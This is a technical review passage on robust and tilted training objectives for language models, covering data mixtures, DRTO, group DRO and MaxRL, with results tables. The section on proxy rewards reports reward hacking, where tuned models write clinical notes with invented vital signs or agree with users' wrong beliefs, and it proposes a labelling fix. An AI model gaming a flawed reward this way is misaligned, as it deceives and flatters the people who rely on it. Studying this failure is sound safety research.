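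In a test with 1-billion-parameter models and a set of domains that grew to 64, the best mixture improved task performance by 12 per cent over weighting domains by size, and matched the performance of that weighting in a third of the steps. The mixture therefore has a large effect on performance, even if finding a good one does not require a worst-case objective. The experiment did not include DoReMi.

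Other recent evidence supports this. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes DoReMi and a related method as notoriously unstable and attributes this to variation between batches. In the Pile experiment, each batch had 512 passages spread over 22 domains, so each domain's excess loss came from only about 23 passages. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) still lists equal weights and size-proportional weights among the strong baselines. *LinMix* (2026) reports that, for models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, a linear regression that predicts performance from the mixture beats methods that sample their trial mixtures at random.

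The same mixture can improve both the average score over domains and the worst domain's score. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), a learned mixture beat equal allocation on average score by 0.028 when the domains were the original sources and by 0.018 when they were eight clusters of similar examples. Its lead on the worst domain's score was larger, at 0.127.

### Tilting over parts of an answer

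In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. PPO, a standard training method, makes a token more likely if its *advantage* is positive, meaning that the token led to a better result than expected, and less likely if its advantage is negative. RTO, a variant of PPO, adds a separate reward for each token.

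*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* applies DRO to RTO, and calls the result DRTO. DRTO splits each answer into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens the model gave a probability below 0.05. The loss of a span is the average PPO loss of its tokens. The adversary can reweight the spans in a batch of 256 answers, within a KL ball of radius 0.01 around weights that treat all answers equally. For each batch, the algorithm finds the tilt that matches this radius and holds the resulting weights fixed while computing the gradient.

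Before the model has changed, a token's PPO loss is minus its advantage, so a positive tilt makes the model learn more from its bad spans than from its good ones. The tilt is mild. By the small-radius formula, the worst case adds 0.14 standard deviations to the average loss, and a span whose loss is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.15 times the weight of an average span. A second version of DRTO uses a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, which adds 0.32 standard deviations. This corresponds to a KL ball about five times as large as the first version's, so comparing the two versions is weak evidence about which divergence is better.

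The baselines were RTO, PPO, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO (which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and two newer methods, DAPO and FlowRL. The table gives percentage accuracy. The first four columns cover Llama3-8B on mathematics and science questions, and the last three cover Qwen3-8B on programming.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
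|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.4 | 63.6 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 84.2 | 68.6 | 37.8 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 86.0 | 62.6 | 40.9 |
| FlowRL | 75.9 | 66.0 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 84.8 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |
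| DRTO, chi-square | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

The chi-square version produced the headline gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500, while the KL version gained 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Each result comes from a single training run. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, both versions clearly beat RTO but did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, so they mostly recovered the performance RTO had lost.

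Some of DRTO's improvement over RTO may come from other differences in how they were trained. According to the listed settings, DRTO started with half of RTO's penalty for departing from the starting model and collected 512 answers per round instead of 256. When training and testing both used GSM8K, so there was no shift, RTO scored 80.2 and the KL version 80.1. One would hope for similar scores here from a method meant to help under shift, but a very weak tilt would also produce them.

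### Worst groups of users and prompts

The same paper's review of earlier work describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and co-workers that maximises performance for the worst group when the preference data have group labels. To see what such an objective does when groups have opposing preferences, suppose 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B prefer short answers, and group A supplies 80 per cent of the data. The model must assign a single probability that a user prefers the short answer, and it is trained with the log loss.

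ERM gives 0.78, with a loss of 0.38 for group A and 1.13 for group B. Min-max training gives 0.5, the only value at which the two losses are equal, at 0.69 each. It gives 0.5 whenever the groups' majorities disagree, whatever the groups' sizes. The trained model then has no preference, much as the min-max classifier abstained where both labels were possible. If the model is given the user's group, it can output 0.9 for group A and 0.3 for group B, which removes the conflict.

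For reasoning tasks, the groups can be prompts of similar difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and computes their advantages by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. They sort prompts into ten bins by *pass@8*, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and keep updating the bins during training. Each bin's weight is e raised to a constant times its smoothed average loss. Apart from a constant, their stated objective is a tilted risk over bins, with every bin counting equally regardless of size.

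They tested a second method, which leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per prompt around an average of four. In theory, the number of attempts for each prompt in a bin should be proportional to the square root of the bin's gradient variance. The table gives pass@8 in per cent for three sizes of Qwen3 model trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

| Model size | GRPO | Weighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
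|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods gained about 5 to 7 points, although Panaganti and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint. Reallocating attempts worked as well as weighting the bins, so these results do not show that the worst-case objective caused the gains. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, they measured worst-group accuracy directly. With a single attempt, it was 33.9 per cent for GRPO, 37.7 per cent for an ordinary form of group DRO and 39.6 per cent for their version.

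It is also unclear how closely the "loss" in this method tracks difficulty. GRPO's advantages add up to zero for every prompt, so until the model starts to change, the average PPO loss is zero for easy and hard prompts alike, and only the penalty for departing from the starting model remains. According to a summary of the training runs, the weight moved to bins with a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, or a success rate of roughly 11 to 25 per cent per attempt. A true worst case over failure rates would have put the weight on prompts that the model never solves. The model would have learned nothing from those prompts, because every advantage is zero when all attempts get the same reward.

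### Reward maximisation as a best-case tilt

A high reward r plays the part of a low loss, with ℓ = −r. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a base model π. If μ is the tuned model's distribution over answers to a prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi),$$

where a larger β allows a larger departure. Let V = (1/β) log E_π[e^{βr}], and let π_r be the base model reweighted in proportion to e^{βr}. Putting t = −β into the earlier identity for the tilted risk, with the base model in place of equal weights, gives

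$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)=V-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_r).$$

The last term is zero only when μ = π_r, so the best achievable value is V, and the tuned model π_r attains it. In terms of losses, V is the negative of the tilted risk at t = −β, with the base model's answers in place of the training examples. Tuning reweights these answers in the same way that the ally reweights training examples.

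If the base model writes answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 equally often, the best tuned model at β = 1 gives them the same weights that losses of 0, 1 and 3 had at t = 1, so it writes the best answer 84 per cent of the time. V is again 2.07, but here the tuned model, rather than an adversary, sets the weights. As β grows, V approaches the highest reward of any answer the base model can produce.

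This optimism is harmless if the reward is right, because the model can choose its own answers, whereas nobody can choose future data. It becomes dangerous when the reward is a flawed *proxy* for what the developers want. An answer that the proxy overrates by δ gets e^{βδ} times the weight it should have relative to a correctly rated one.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case where the base model writes a bad answer with small probability ε. The true reward is 0 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, but the proxy gives bad ones γ. The tuned model's probability of a bad answer is then

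$$\frac{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, half of the tuned model's answers are bad at β = 4.6, and 99.6 per cent are bad at β = 10. This happens even though the proxy looks well calibrated on the base model's answers, where its average error is only 0.02.

Correcting the proxy with expert labels may not help if the labelled answers come from the base model, because the sample will contain few of the answers that the proxy overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the answers from an *envelope* instead. For each possible answer, they take the highest probability that tuning could give it under any reward close enough to the proxy, and rescale these values to sum to one. This distribution minimises the largest ratio of an answer's probability after tuning to its probability of being drawn for labelling. That ratio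 appears in their bound on the harm from errors that remain in the corrected proxy.

In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes, and a second model scored them for completeness. The scorer gave higher scores to notes with vital signs, including invented ones. A stronger language model stood in for physicians, and another rewrote the scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before tuning, 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 updates, the share was 19.8 per cent when the labelled notes came from the base model and 1.0 per cent when they came from the envelope. The reference model's quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563 in the first case and rose to 0.658 in the second.

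A second experiment computed the tilt exactly. A model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. At β = 4, the tilt raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The error rate stayed above 33 per cent with 256 labels from the base model, but fell to 2.1 per cent with 256 labels from the envelope. The theory assumes that the true reward lies close to the proxy, which developers usually can't check, and that the tilt is exact, which real training only approximates. But the clinical experiment suggests that the method can work even when neither assumption holds exactly.

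### Pass/fail rewards and the logarithm of success

Many reasoning tasks have a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, then

$$V(p)=\frac1\beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{\beta}\right)=1+\frac1\beta\log\left(p+(1-p)e^{-\beta}\right).$$

Training can use V as the objective and adjust p to raise it, rather than treating V as the best value a fixed base model can reach. For large β, the term with e^{−β} vanishes and V is approximately 1 + (log p)/β. Maximising the average of V over prompts is then the same as maximising the average of log p. In the limit itself, V equals 1 for every prompt that the model ever solves, so a higher p raises V on these prompts only at finite β.

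The derivative of βV with respect to p gives the weight that each prompt's success probability receives in training:

$$\frac{1}{p+c},\qquad c=\frac{1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

For p well above c, this is close to 1/p, so an optimistic tilt, which favours high-reward answers within each prompt, also gives more weight to hard prompts. For example, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on one prompt adds less to the average reward than raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 on another, but about seven times as much to the average of log p.

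This depends on taking the logarithm separately for each prompt. If all answers to all prompts went into one tilted average, the result would depend only on the average success rate, and every finite β would rank models the same way average reward does, as in the earlier result for the 0–1 loss. The objective here has two levels of tilt, −β within each prompt and 0 across prompts.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches log p by another route. The Taylor series of the logarithm gives

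$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k,\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Average reward keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, samples N answers and averages the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct ones, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of by N. If none is correct, the prompt contributes nothing. In expectation, this gives exactly the first N terms of the series, so sampling more answers changes the objective as well as reducing noise. (A version that subtracts a baseline gives N − 1 terms.)

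Summing N terms gives a prompt the weight (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is about 1/p for easier prompts and never exceeds N. The exponential objective similarly caps the weight at e^β − 1, so N answers correspond roughly to β = log(N + 1), or 2.8 for 16 answers. The table gives the weights at different success rates, relative to a prompt with p = 0.5. The GRPO row assumes many samples per prompt.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
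|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 30 | 4.7 | 0.56 |
| log p | 50 | 5 | 0.56 |
| MaxRL, 16 answers | 7.4 | 4.1 | 0.56 |
| pass@8 alone | 119 | 61 | 0.00001 |
| GRPO | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

GRPO already gives extra weight to hard prompts because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, but it gives just as much to nearly solved ones. Training on pass@8 alone gives almost no weight to a prompt once the model solves it most of the time.

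MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO and RLOO (which maximises average reward) on every model and task tested. On mathematics, it needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO at test time to reach the same result, provided a perfect checker could pick out the correct answer. *RL2ML* (2026) builds further objectives that lie between average reward and log p for a limited number of samples. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from the log p objective.

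Maximizing log p weights each prompt by 1/p, which relies on a correct pass/fail check. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of answers to a prompt that the model can't solve, the prompt appears to have p = 0.01. It then gets 50 times the weight of a prompt that the model solves half the time, and it only trains the model to produce more of the wrongly accepted answers.
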